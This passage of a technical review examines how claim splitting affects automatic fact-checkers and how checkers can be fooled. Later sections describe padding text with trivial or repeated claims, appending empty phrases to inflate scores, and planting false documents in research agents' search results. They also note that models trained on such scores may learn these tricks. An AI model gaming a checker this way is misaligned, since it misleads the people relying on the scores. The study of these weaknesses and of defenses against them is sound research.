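*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) computed FActScores for 6,000 biographies using six different splitters. Min and colleagues had generated the biographies with 12 language models. Five splitters prompt a language model, with different instructions and worked examples, and one of these also gives the model a grammatical analysis of the sentence. The sixth, PredPatt, uses grammar rules to extract fragments, which a language model then turns into sentences.

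| Splitter | Claims per biography | Share that the original sentence supports | GPT-4's FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanner and colleagues' own | 43.5 | 96.0% | 51.1 |
| FActScore's examples, different instruction | 32.9 | 97.2% | 56.1 |
| FActScore's | 32.6 | 97.2% | 55.9 |
| Prompt with grammatical analysis | 28.1 | 93.9% | 53.3 |
| WiCE's (from a collection of Wikipedia claims) | 20.2 | 98.1% | 54.8 |
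| PredPatt | 33.2 | 86.0% | 35.6 |

The first two columns of figures are averages over all 12 models. GPT-4's score varies by 5 points across the five prompted splitters, even though the biographies, the knowledge source and the verifier stay the same. This is more than the 3.7-point gap between GPT-4 and ChatGPT under FActScore's own splitter. The ranking is more stable than the scores. GPT-4 comes first and ChatGPT second with all five prompted splitters, but GPT-4 drops to third with PredPatt. PredPatt also makes obvious mistakes. From a sentence about John Nash's bachelor's and master's degrees, it produced "The bachelor possessed a master's degree."

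Wanner and colleagues introduced DecompScore to compare the splitters. It reuses FActScore's procedure but gives the verifier the original sentence instead of Wikipedia, to check whether the sentence makes each claim. DecompScore is the average number of claims per biography that pass this check. The researchers count claims because a splitter produces more of them when it covers more of a sentence and divides it more finely. The share of supported claims would not show this, since a splitter that returned every sentence unchanged would get 100%. Their own splitter scored highest, with 42.3, compared with 31.7 for FActScore's and 20.0 for WiCE's. It follows Bertrand Russell's idea that the simplest facts either give one thing a property or relate two things to each other. The researchers split 21 example sentences by hand in this way and put them in the prompt.

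A high DecompScore is not always good, because the formula does not penalize repeated or trivial claims. A splitter that listed each claim twice would double its score. Separating the prize from the year in the Marie Curie sentence discussed earlier would also raise the score, even though that split hides the error. Wanner and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know the best score for a given text, and they also judged the splits of two sentences by eye.

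### Why accurate splitting can still change the score

The scores may vary because the splitters add things the text did not say. Wanner and colleagues tested this by removing every claim that the original sentence did not support and scoring the rest. If added material were the cause, the scores should have moved closer together, but for GPT-4 the gap between their own splitter and the highest-scoring one grew slightly, from 5.0 to 5.6 points.

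The remaining explanation is that different splitters weight the same content differently. The Curie sentence scored anywhere from 50% to 100% depending on the split, although it supports every claim in each list.

With FActScore's splitter, the filtering removed only 0.6 of ChatGPT's 33 claims per biography but had the side effect of raising ChatGPT's score from 52.2 to 59.9. The collection includes refusals such as "I'm sorry, I don't have any information," which the splitters also turned into claims. The filter probably removed every claim from many of these refusals, which dropped them from the average.

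Other researchers have inspected the splits directly and found few mistakes. *Factcheck-Bench* (2023) compares ChatGPT's splitting of 277 sentences with human annotations. For 211 sentences, ChatGPT and the annotators produced the same number of claims, with nearly identical wording. ChatGPT produced more claims than the annotators for 48 sentences and fewer for 18. The paper describes annotators "adding" claims, which suggests that they edited ChatGPT's list. If so, some of the agreement comes from annotators starting with ChatGPT's claims.

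For *VetScore*, the checker for veterinary advice, researchers reviewed 120 random text segments and found problems in how 11 had been split. Five splits slightly changed the meaning, three left part of the text unsplit, two contained an unresolved reference, and one produced an uninformative claim. No split added or omitted information. The researchers corrected the faulty splits by hand and reran the rest of the checker. The scores of the affected segments changed by 0.07 on average, or 0.006 averaged over all 120.

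This result is compatible with the 5-point variation in GPT-4's score because the VetScore corrections fixed mistakes but kept the same definition of a single claim, whereas Wanner and colleagues changed the definition. Reviewing individual claims can show that a splitter follows its instructions well, but not that the instructions produce the right weights, and there may be no right weights for a percentage score.

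### Splitting with the evidence held fixed

The accuracy of verdicts is easier to test, because human labels exist. In *MiniCheck*, Tang and colleagues had eight verifiers check whole sentences against documents, then check the atomic claims in those sentences against the same documents. In the second test, a sentence counted as supported only if the verifier accepted all of its claims. GPT-4's balanced accuracy rose by 0.3 points to 75.6%, and the best MiniCheck model's fell by 1.4 points to 73.3%. Changes for the other six verifiers ranged from −3.3 to +1.2 points.

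A sentence typically contained two to four claims, so splitting required about two to four times as many checks. The cost of running GPT-4 on the test set rose from $107 to $212. Tang and colleagues advise against this expense until splitting clearly improves accuracy. Their own models had little to gain because they were trained to check several facts in a sentence at once. But two of the older verifiers without that training also got worse.

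The strict rule for combining verdicts may hide some of the benefit of splitting. Even if a verifier judges short claims more accurately than long ones, each extra claim is another chance to reject a true sentence by mistake. The test also didn't cover searching for evidence, because the verifiers already had the documents. Tang and colleagues note that a checker may still need to split a sentence to find the right pages.

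### Simpler claims against added errors

In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) included the search in their experiment. They used a separate query for each claim and compared the results with those for the undivided text. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent for two of their four collections, WiCE (single claims from Wikipedia) and FELM (ChatGPT answers). AlignScore is an older and weaker verifier, and MiniCheck is the 7-billion-parameter version.

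| Collection | Verifier | Undivided | VeriScore's splitter | FActScore's splitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE | AlignScore | 54.8 | 52.2 | 56.9 |
| WiCE | MiniCheck | 80.0 | 74.7 | 71.1 |
| FELM | MiniCheck | 56.8 | 59.0 | 56.3 |
| FELM | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3 | 67.3 | 57.9 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that splitting generally helps weak verifiers and harms strong ones. These figures are better evidence for the harm than for the help. AlignScore gained at most 2 points and still performed close to chance. GPT-4o-mini, the stronger verifier on FELM, also gained 2 points with VeriScore's splitter. The largest effects were losses of about 9 and 7 points, when a strong verifier checked claims from FActScore's splitter, which produced the most claims.

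Hu and colleagues examined cases in which the verdict was right for the undivided text but wrong after splitting, and found four kinds of error: omitted context, ambiguous wording, too many fragments, and changed meaning. One text ended with the claim that the Sukhoi Su-57 fighter's success would depend on factors including its performance in combat. FActScore's splitter produced "One factor is its performance in combat situations," which does not mention the aircraft. VeriScore's splitter left out the factors.

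Some of these errors are easy to repair. When GPT-4o listed the errors in a split and then revised it, GPT-4o-mini's balanced accuracy on FELM rose from 57.9% to 67.0% with FActScore's splitter and from 67.3% to 68.3% with VeriScore's. Much of the harm from FActScore's splitter therefore came from poor splits. Even after the repair, however, balanced accuracy with FActScore's splitter was less than 2 points higher than with no splitting, and F1 was 1 point lower.

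Hu and colleagues describe the trade-off with a simple model. Let *A*(*k*) be the verifier's accuracy on text of complexity *k*. The original text has complexity *k*<sub>o</sub> and the split claims have a lower average complexity *k*<sub>d</sub>. If *e* is the chance that a single search spoils the verdict, and *E* the combined chance that splitting and the additional searches spoil it, splitting helps when

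*A*(*k*<sub>d</sub>)(1 − *E*) > *A*(*k*<sub>o</sub>)(1 − *e*).

Suppose *e* is 5%. If a weak verifier judges 70% of long texts and 90% of short claims correctly, splitting helps as long as *E* is below 26%. If a strong verifier judges 88% of long texts and 92% of short claims correctly, *E* has to be below 9%. The better the verifier handles long texts, the less error splitting can add and still help. Hu and colleagues did not measure *E* or *e*, so the model explains the pattern but cannot predict when to split.

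They varied the two things that the model depends on, the length of the text and the number of claims. They assembled 3,000 texts of one to nine sentences from answers by Microsoft's Bing Chat and had GPT-4o split each into a set number of claims, from two to nine. For single sentences, F1 fell from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine claims. For texts of five sentences, it rose from 0.75 without splitting to 0.86 with three or four claims, then fell to 0.79 with nine. At every length, F1 was highest with no more claims than the text had sentences.

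This is far coarser than FActScore's splitting, which yielded an average of 4.4 pieces of information per ChatGPT sentence. But Hu and colleagues wanted a single verdict on the whole text, and detecting one false statement is enough for that. Giving a percentage score requires knowing how much of the text is false, and correcting it requires knowing where the error is.

Another of their experiments is less convincing. They lengthened the WiCE claims by adding the sentences that came before them on Wikipedia but kept the original labels, even though a label for one sentence may be wrong for a whole paragraph. Accuracy without splitting fell from 80% to 56%. Splitting now helped, but by at most 1 point.

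How the verdicts are combined also matters. Hu and colleagues took the harmonic mean of the verifier's scores for the individual claims and accepted the text if the result was above 0.5. Suppose the verifier gives each true claim 0.95 and a false one 0.2. With two true claims and one false one, the mean is 0.42 and the text fails, but with eight true claims and the same false one, the mean is 0.67 and the text passes. A splitter that divides the true parts of a text more finely can therefore cause a text with an error to pass, even if the verifier's judgments do not change.

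### Giving each claim its own evidence

Splitting may also fail because the evidence stays in one block. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, using 399 complex rumors that spread on Twitter during five news events. They split the rumors into 1,169 claims. Three PhD students gave each claim a verdict and, in news articles published within two days of the event, marked the sentences that justified it. The language model Qwen3-14B then judged whole rumors as true or false.

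| What the model received | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| The undivided rumor and all the evidence | 0.564 |
| The split claims, with all the evidence repeated after each | 0.581 |
| The same, plus the correct verdict on each claim | 0.587 |
| The split claims, each with its own evidence | 0.549 |
| The same, plus the correct verdict on each claim | 0.627 |

The study's main result is that the last row scores 0.063 higher than the first. Akhter and colleagues conclude that splitting helps when the evidence matches each claim and the verdicts on the claims are reliable. However, the model in the last row was given the correct verdict for every part of the rumor. Matched evidence without verdicts produced no clear gain. F1 was slightly lower than without splitting, and balanced accuracy was slightly higher (0.622 against 0.607).

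A working checker has to predict the verdict on each claim. When Qwen's own predictions replaced the correct verdicts, F1 was 0.596 with matched evidence and 0.434 with repeated evidence. These figures come from a smaller test set and vary between runs, but the difference is large. Mistaken verdicts seem to do much less harm when the relevant passage is next to each claim, perhaps because the model can then detect the mistake.

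The kind of mistake a model makes may also matter. A second, smaller model was worse than Qwen at judging individual claims, with a macro-F1 of 46% against 57%. Yet with matched evidence, its verdicts led to almost the same result for whole rumors, 0.584. It answered "unverified" for 35% of the claims, compared with 16% for Qwen. Akhter and colleagues suggest that a missing verdict misleads the final judgment less than a wrong one, but this remains a hypothesis because the smaller model's results varied so much between runs.

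They also tested splitting on two other collections, with repeated evidence and no verdicts. On 163 claims about COVID-19, the change was too small to distinguish from chance. On 1,181 claims from MMM-Fact, which covers many subjects and gives 6 to 10 sources per claim, F1 fell from 0.755 to 0.688. Part of that drop may have occurred because the model had to read the same sources again after every claim in one long prompt. A checker such as FActScore would avoid this problem because it judges each claim in a separate call.

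### Two studies that report gains

*CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) found that splitting claims raised accuracy on all five collections tested. Its splitter checks its own output for dropped names, dates and numbers, for repetition, and for claims that still contain two statements, and repairs any problems it finds. The same verifier judged the undivided claims, CREDENCE's claims and those produced with FActScore's prompt. The figures are accuracy in percent.

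| Collection | Undivided | CREDENCE | FActScore's splitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 89.8 | 90.0 | 80.9 |
| PubHealth | 68.8 | 69.9 | 68.6 |
| LIAR-PLUS | 51.1 | 67.0 | 58.3 |
| SciFact | 54.1 | 79.9 | 75.4 |
| CovidFact | 69.1 | 71.2 | 49.4 |

An example from SciFact shows how splitting can help. One claim is that a gene variant, APOE4, increases two substances linked to Alzheimer's disease and delays the degeneration of certain neurons. A second claim is identical except that the variant causes the degeneration. The first is labelled supported and the second refuted, but the verifier accepted both when it judged each one whole. Tran and colleagues think that strong evidence for the two increases outweighed the contradiction about degeneration. When the verifier judged the part about degeneration alone, it caught the error.

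The gain of 26 points on SciFact is probably not all due to cases like this. The researchers found that only 12% of the claims use a conjunction to join assertions. Other constructions can combine assertions too, but the rule for combining verdicts may also explain part of the gain. Tran and colleagues describe this rule in two conflicting ways, first as a majority vote and later as a rule under which one refuted part refutes the whole claim. The second version makes a verdict of "refuted" more likely, and that is the correct verdict for 124 of the 188 claims. Answering "refuted" every time would score 66%, 12 points better than the verifier did on undivided claims. A fairer comparison would adjust the verifier's threshold so that it refuted the same number of claims with and without splitting.

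On FEVER, whose claims are already short, CREDENCE made almost no difference and FActScore's splitter lowered the score by 9 points. Tran and colleagues attribute FActScore's poor results partly to lost details. The splitter dropped the number from "1,000 years" in one case, and in another it turned a statement about what people "said they thought" into one about what they believed.

In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) trained a model to split text into claims instead of writing better instructions. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on splits written by a much larger one. They then rewarded it for correct formatting, for claims that met a quality checklist, and for splits that led a MiniCheck verifier to the right verdict. Balanced accuracy averaged 71.4% over six test settings, compared with 69.6% for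 VeriScore's prompt and 64.3% for FActScore's. The trained splitter and VeriScore's prompt both produced about 8 claims per text, while FActScore's produced 23.

Magomere and colleagues did not test undivided text, so their results show that some splitters are better than others but don't show whether splitting is better than leaving the text whole. Their splitter's advantage also depends on the verifier. With a verifier not used in training, it beat the same model without that training in only four of the six settings. On the longest answers, which came from Bing Chat, no splitter did much better than guessing.

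Three of the researchers also rated splits without knowing which system had made them. FActScore's splitter covered the content as fully as the trained one but scored close to zero for avoiding overlap. It produced claims such as "12 Feb. 2025 is a date." Such a claim would raise the splitter's DecompScore, even though a checker would have to run another search for it and could make another error.

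### How large a claim should be

The best claim size may depend on the verifier. In *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025) measure size as the base-2 logarithm of the number of pieces of information in a claim, so claims with one, two and four pieces have sizes 0, 1 and 2. They built test claims of each size by joining atomic claims that Min and colleagues' annotators had checked. They also split some atomic claims further, into near-empty statements. For example, a claim about a poetry collection called *The String* yielded "String exists."

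Different verifiers were most confident on claims of different sizes. Inst-LLaMA with retrieved passages, one of the verifiers that Min and colleagues tested, was most confident when a claim contained two pieces of information, although FActScore's splitter is designed to produce claims with one. Lu and colleagues therefore trained a small program to decide whether to split each claim again. Its reward is the change in the verifier's confidence, defined as the difference between the verifier's probabilities for "True" and "False." Accuracy was 12 percentage points higher on average than with existing splitters.

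Confidence is a convenient reward because it requires no human labels, and it correlated closely with accuracy in these tests (0.88). But a verifier can assign high confidence to a wrong verdict. When Magomere and colleagues tested the method on their own six settings, it produced only 1.7 claims per text and reached a balanced accuracy of 64.7%, lower than with VeriScore's prompt. On the Bing Chat answers, it accepted 94% of the supported texts but rejected only 8% of the unsupported ones. The comparison is not entirely fair, since they kept the method's original verifier and used a different one for the other splitters.

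In their own training, the splitter similarly made fewer, larger claims when it was rewarded only for formatting and for the verifier's performance. It did better than the untrained model on biographies, the kind of text it had trained on, but worse on FELM. Adding the quality checklist and examples from the larger model removed most of the loss on FELM. A claim size that suits one verifier on one kind of text may therefore not suit a different verifier or kind of text.

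### One name, two people

Splitting also removes context. Suppose an answer about Michael Jordan, the machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, states that he was born in 1956. The claim "Michael Jordan was born in 1956" is true of him but false of the basketball player, who was born in 1963. A web search would mostly return pages about the player, so the verifier would reject a true claim, even though the splitter followed the text exactly and replaced "he" with the full name.

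Adding "the machine-learning researcher" solves the problem, but adding more detail can create another. If the answer also says, wrongly, that he teaches at Stanford, the splitter might write "Michael Jordan, the machine-learning researcher at Stanford, was born in 1956." That claim could then be marked wrong because of the university, even though the birth year is correct. If the splitter uses the same description in ten claims, the one mistake could be counted ten times.

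Molecular Facts, by Gunjal and Durrett, aims for the shortest claim that a reader can understand on its own. DnDScore gives the verifier the context alongside the short claim, so that the verifier can tell whom the claim is about without judging the context as well. Claimify, by Metropolitansky and Larson, resolves ambiguity in a separate step, after choosing the sentences and before extracting the claims. The splitter trained by Magomere and colleagues can also report that the surrounding text does not make clear what a sentence refers to.

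In *MiniCheck*, Tang and colleagues tested whether verdicts improve when sentences are given enough context to make sense alone. GPT-4 rewrote sentences from seven collections, changing between 11% and 57% of them, depending on the collection. GPT-4's accuracy as a verifier stayed the same, and no other verifier improved. The verifiers already had documents about the right person or event, so they could usually infer who "he" was. Tang and colleagues still expect the added context to be important when a program has to search for the documents.

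Some measures of splitting quality penalize replacing pronouns with names. Tran and colleagues compared machine splits with sentences that Wikipedia editors had divided, such as "She has been a member of the Riksdag since 1998." Gemini Flash usually replaced "she" with the politician's name, which is more useful for a web search, but it scored lower than two smaller models that kept more of the pronouns.

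### When to split

Whether to split the text depends mostly on the purpose of the check. To correct a text or show a reader which part is wrong, a checker has to judge the parts separately, even if this doesn't make the overall verdict more accurate. If the purpose is only to accept or reject a sentence and the evidence is already at hand, a good verifier can usually judge the whole sentence at once, with a half to a quarter of the computation.

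Splitting a text is most likely to improve the verdict when its statements need different evidence, the checker can find that evidence for each one, and the verifier tends to miss a false detail among true ones. The parts also have to matter to the verdict. In *Think Right, Not More* (2025), breaking claims about numbers into yes-or-no questions made the verdicts less accurate, mainly because some questions drew the model's reasoning toward side issues. The questions also had little to add, because sampling several lines of reasoning about the undivided claim already covered its different aspects.

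Because the results vary so much with the verifier and the kind of text, anyone building a checker should test it on a labelled sample with and without splitting. The version without splitting should use the same evidence and reject about the same share of texts. Otherwise, the effect of a better search or a stricter rule for combining verdicts can be mistaken for a benefit of splitting.

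## Texts written to mislead the checker

A checker can do well on a labelled sample of ordinary answers and still have weaknesses that appear only when someone writes text specifically to score well. Researchers use adversarial experiments to find them. Better verifiers reduce some of these weaknesses, but even a perfect verifier would not remove those that come from judging claims one at a time.

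### Repetition and obvious facts

Adding easy true claims to a text raises its precision. Suppose a biography has 40 claims, of which 10 are supported. Adding 20 differently worded statements that its subject plays football would raise its precision from 25% to 50% without correcting any of the 30 unsupported claims.

In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral 7B and GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, to write this way. They trained one version of each model to state the obvious, as in "Kalki Koechlin is capable of breathing," and another to repeat a single fact, such as that the actor Emmett Skilton comes from New Zealand. The table shows their scores on biographies.

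| Text | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary biographies | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, obvious facts | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repetition | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, obvious facts | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repetition | 35.4% | 5.4% |

GPT-2 biographies that stated the obvious scored 28 points higher than Mistral's ordinary biographies. Repetition did not work for GPT-2, probably because a model has to produce at least one true fact before it can repeat it. The same tricks worked on SAFE, raising Mistral's score from 61.7% to more than 80%.

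In a second experiment, Jiang and colleagues took ordinary answers, made about half of the supported claims false, and added sentences from the trained models. Fewer than ten added sentences were enough to give the altered text a higher score than the original. This matters most when developers train a model to raise its score, because the model may learn these tricks even if no one intends it to.

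Core, their repair, sits between the splitter and the verifier and chooses which claims to check:

1. The checker splits the text as usual.
2. An entailment model tests whether each claim follows from the sentence it came from. The user sets the minimum share of chosen claims that must pass.
3. The same model compares every pair of claims. If one entails the other, Core can keep only one of them.
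4. Each claim *c* gets a weight for how surprising it is. The user supplies a list of statements that are true of almost any subject, such as "X is a person" and "X exists". A second model estimates the probability of *c* given each statement *h* on the list, and the weight is the smallest value of −log *P*(*c* | *h*). With natural logarithms, a claim with a probability of 95% has a weight of 0.05, and one with a probability of 1% has a weight of 4.6. Core then subtracts a small amount, so claims that follow from the list end up below zero.
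5. An optimization program finds the set of claims with the highest total weight that satisfies the rules in steps 2 and 3.

The verifier checks only the claims that Core selects, and the score is the share that are supported. For example, a splitter might produce four claims from a sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins, namely that he was a pilot, that he was a command module pilot, that he held this post on Apollo 11, and that he did so in 1969. The last claim entails the other three, so Core keeps only that one, because the weights favor the most specific claim. The weights also penalize a model that hedges by asserting both alternatives. If a model's answer includes the claims that a coin landed heads and that it landed tails, checking them separately would give a score of 50%. Core instead selects the combined claim, which is false, so the answer scores zero.

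With Core, the padded texts scored below Mistral's ordinary answers in every test. But these texts used the two tricks that Core was designed to stop, and Jiang and colleagues do not expect it to stop all others. Core also lowered the score of Mistral's ordinary answers to medical questions from 83.4% to 71.3%, perhaps because the overlapping and unsurprising claims it drops are usually true. Since the weights decide only which claims count, an answer that makes only one claim, surprising and true, still scores 100%.

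### True claims that add up to a falsehood

Padding hides errors among true claims, but a text can also be false when every claim in it is supported. For example, a biography of Dick Hanley written by Llama 2 13B has a FActScore of 100%, although it mixes up two men with that name. It gives his birth year as 1936 and his death year as 1970. Wikipedia confirms both dates, but the first is for a swimmer and the second is for an American football coach.

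In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) tested how readily models make this mistake. They collected 500 names from Wikipedia, each shared by an average of 4.6 people, and asked models to write a biography from five retrieved passages, without telling them to mislead. Jiang and colleagues point out that FActScore's own test had avoided the problem by using only people whose names lead to a single Wikipedia page.

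Chiang and Lee's fix, D-FActScore, first groups the claims that a reader would take to be about the same person. It then finds the Wikipedia article that best matches each group and checks the group against that article alone. A text that clearly separates two people with the same name forms two groups, so its score doesn't drop. Three annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models with both FActScore and D-FActScore, and Chiang and Lee also built an automatic version.

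| Model | FActScore (human) | D-FActScore (human) | D-FActScore (automatic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 | 96.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8 | 78.4 | 86.4 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9 | 83.2 | 88.5 |

The new score reverses the order of Llama and Tulu because Llama copied more faithfully from the passages, but Tulu was better at distinguishing people with the same name. The automatic version ranks the models as the annotators did but scores them 4 to 8 points too high, so it misses much of the problem it was designed to measure. It also relies on Wikipedia having a separate page for each person. On the open web, a checker would first have to work out which pages are about the same Dick Hanley.

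The order of events can mislead too. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives the example of a story in which Mike is violent toward Amy, she leaves him, and she later goes out with John. If the outing comes first, it seems to have provoked the violence.

MontageLie is a test set built from 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. GPT-4o-mini listed the events in each summary, and a program shuffled them. The model then wrote a new text one event at a time, and was told that each event happened after the previous ones. The difficulty depends on the share of event pairs whose order is reversed, from 80–90% at the easiest level to 5–15% at the hardest. Ten events form 45 pairs, so the hardest level reverses three to six of them. The test set also includes correct summaries rewritten with devices such as flashbacks, so that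 a checker cannot succeed just by penalizing an unusual order of telling. In a sample of 200 shuffled texts, annotators found that nearly all kept the events intact but changed the meaning.

The measure was the chance that a checker scores a correct summary above a shuffled one, so guessing gives 50%. FActScore got 50.45%. The best existing method, GPT-4o-mini judging the whole text at once, got 64.23%. The same model served as FActScore's verifier in this test. Newer models may do much better at judging whole texts, but a better verifier would not help FActScore, because it checks each event separately and both texts would get a perfect score if every verdict were correct.

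Judging each claim independently misses both kinds of falsehood because the error lies in how the facts are related. The Hanley biography describes one man who was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The checker checks whether a Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and whether a Dick Hanley died in 1970, but not whether they are the same man, much as an unlucky split hid the error in the Curie sentence. In the story about Amy, the false part is "before", which relates one event to another. A splitter could in principle write such relations out as claims ("Dick Hanley the swimmer died in 1970"), but one that works sentence by sentence often misses them.

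DoveScore, the repair for shuffled events, adds the missing relation to the score. It separates events from lasting descriptions and checks both kinds of claim against the source. It then lists the correct events twice, in the order in which they happened according to the source and according to the text, and compares the lists. The score is

α × *S*<sub>E</sub> × *S*<sub>EO</sub> + (1 − α) × *S*<sub>D</sub>,

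where α is the share of claims that are events, *S*<sub>E</sub> and *S*<sub>D</sub> are the supported shares of events and descriptions, and *S*<sub>EO</sub> is the share of event pairs in the right order. If all ten claims in a text are supported, eight of them are events, and 30% of the event pairs are reversed, the text scores 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.76 instead of 1.

DoveScore reached 65.25%, far above FActScore but only one point above GPT-4o-mini's judgment of the whole text. It mostly recovers information lost by splitting the text into claims. Each of the two repairs also covers only one relation, and neither would catch Chiang and Lee's example of a false cause, that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain.

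### Order, grouping and completeness

Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, object to adding relations one at a time. They argue that a flat list of independent facts cannot express what makes an answer good. For example, two answers about which dishes use an ingredient may name different dishes and be equally good, but an answer about how an object reached its modern form is in error if it gives the stages in the wrong order, even when each stage is correct.

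In the GAMUT benchmark, each of 1,813 questions comes with a structured description of a complete answer. The description can contain single facts, lists in which every item is required, lists in which only some items are required, ordered processes, and relationships. Fixed rules then turn it into yes-or-no checks. If an answer needs to name any two of seven dishes, one essential check tests whether it names at least two, and seven less important checks each test for one dish. A process produces one check for each step and another for the order.

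A language model marks each check as met, partly met, missing or contradicted. With *M*, *P*, *S* and *C* as the numbers of these verdicts, the score for one level of importance is

(*M* + 0.5*P* − 2*C*) / (*M* + *P* + *S* + 2*C*).

An answer that meets six checks, partly meets two, misses one and contradicts one scores 5/11, or 45%. If it had left out the contradicted point instead, it would have scored 70%. Essential content makes up 60% of the final score, valuable content 30% and background 10%.

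This design resists padding, because repeating a fact cannot satisfy a second check and an obvious fact satisfies none. Chen and colleagues report that 98% of their questions need more than single facts. Their conclusion that a flat list would be wrong for nearly all of these questions overstates the case against claim-by-claim checkers. Lists with interchangeable items appear in 86% of the questions, and ordered processes in only 17%. Interchangeable items are a problem for recall but do not distort precision, because a precision checker takes its claims from the answer itself. GAMUT's final checklist is also flat, though some of its checks test order or coverage.

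The two methods therefore complement each other. GAMUT ignores any dish not on its list, so a wrong dish may not lower the score, whereas FActScore would count it as unsupported. GAMUT works only for questions that already have a rubric, which people have to verify.

### Empty phrases that raise the score

The verifier can also respond to words that carry no information. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, studied programs that score a summary's consistency with a supplied document. They found that "document discusses" was one of the word pairs that were unusually common in the highest-scoring summaries. They then tested the fragment "the document discusses" and the sentence "The summary entails information in the document", both alone and at the end of real summaries.

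Four of the six programs (SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck) scored the phrases alone more than 0.2 points higher than the real summaries, on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding the phrases to a summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15 points, about as much as correcting its factual errors did. In one example, picked because it was striking, MiniCheck gave the claim that water has a "structural memory" a score of 0.005, which rose to 0.49 when "The document discusses" was added after it.

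Splitting the text into claims would only partly help. If the claim about water were judged separately, the phrase would not affect its verdict. But AlignScore and SummaC already judge sentences separately and still gave higher scores with the phrase included, probably because it counted as one more well-supported sentence. A splitter that extracts only verifiable claims, as VeriScore's does, should discard the phrase.

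The phrases hardly changed GPT-4o-mini's scores when it was prompted to judge consistency directly, but it sometimes relied on knowledge from its training instead of the source text. Ramprasad and Wallace gave it altered Wikipedia articles that supported false claims. A test of support should depend only on the article, so the false claim should have scored higher than the true one, but in 3.1% of cases it scored lower. The effect is small, though with unaltered articles the unsupported claim scored higher in only 0.2% of cases.

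They offer no tested fix, but they recommend scoring only the main content of a summary and building test sets that pair each summary with both a factual correction and a harmless rewording. They argue that the weakness matters even if nobody writes "the document discusses" at the end of a summary, because developers present these programs as suitable for any document and summary, and a model trained to raise such a score could learn to add the phrase.

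### False evidence

A writer who cannot fool the verifier can try to change the evidence it reads. Zhu, Li and colleagues tested this in *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (July 2026) with research agents, programs that search repeatedly and write a long report. For each of 100 research tasks, they invented a false conclusion and had a language model write documents supporting it. One set describes a fictitious new keyword in the chemistry program Gaussian that supposedly solves a problem with electric fields, improves accuracy by 17.3%, and is already used by 92% of research groups. The documents varied in style and in the standing of the supposed institution, and 5,933 passed quality control.

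Zhu and colleagues inserted misleading documents directly into the agents' search results, without publishing them online, and counted how many reports endorsed the false conclusion. No reports endorsed it when the documents were absent. Adding one document raised the share to 54.7%, averaged over two open-source agents, each running on three models. Three documents raised it to 61.0%, and adding more had no further effect.

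Documents that looked like scientific papers misled the agents in 61.0% of cases, compared with 37.5% for social media posts. Timing mattered more than appearance: 40.5% of reports adopted the documents' conclusion when the documents appeared in the first search, and 85.5% did when they appeared just before the agent wrote its report, too late for further research to displace them. Google's Gemini Deep Research was also misled, at rates of 27% with one document and 54% with three.

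The agents' models could recognize the documents as false. Zhu and colleagues kept a document only if five models with web search all judged it misleading, and those five included the three that ran the agents. These three models still accepted the documents when writing a report with the false evidence among their search results.

One defense was to have a second agent check the finished report claim by claim. It picked out the important claims, searched for evidence on each, corrected those the evidence contradicted, and qualified or removed those without support. For one of the open-source agents, DeerFlow, this reduced adoption from 60–76% to 20–58%, depending on the model. Instructing the agent to verify evidence during its research reduced adoption to 37–57%. Using both defenses worked best for two of the models, but for the third it left adoption at 62%, higher than with either defense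 alone. *SafeSearch* (2025), which tested search agents on 300 cases of unreliable results, also found that reminders gave limited protection.

The second agent searched the same contaminated collection as the first, so it could find the false document again and accept it as confirmation. A checker that treats its source as reliable will pass on such an error even if every step works correctly. Retrieval finds the planted document because it matches the false claim best, and the verifier then correctly returns "supported". VeriScore's rule for conflicting evidence would not help with the Gaussian keyword, because people rarely write pages denying the existence of something unknown.

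To catch the error, a checker needs to know who published the source, whether anyone independent confirms the claim, and whether an official record, such as the program's manual, mentions it. The checker could also use a separate collection, but Zhu and colleagues deliberately kept the evidence the same. Older verifiers had the same weakness. A table in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) shows that an attack that adds misleading evidence reduced the accuracy of three FEVER systems from 71–76% to 29–52%.

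### How often such failures happen

In *DECEIVE-AFC* (2026), rewriting claims reduced the accuracy of a fact-checking model with web search from 90.5% to 57.4%. Such a drop shows a weakness in the model only if the rewritten claims keep their original meaning, so an attack's success rate alone can be misleading.

In *AtomEval*, Cen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether false claims from FEVER were still making the same false claim after being rewritten to mislead a verifier. One claim was that the film *Reign Over Me* was made in 2010. A model rewrote it with the correct year, 2007, and the verifier stopped rejecting it, which the usual measure counts as a successful attack. In the most extreme case, where the rewriting model weakened or removed details, 294 of the 375 attacks (78.40%) succeeded by the usual measure, but only 1 of the 375 (0.27%) still made the original false claim.

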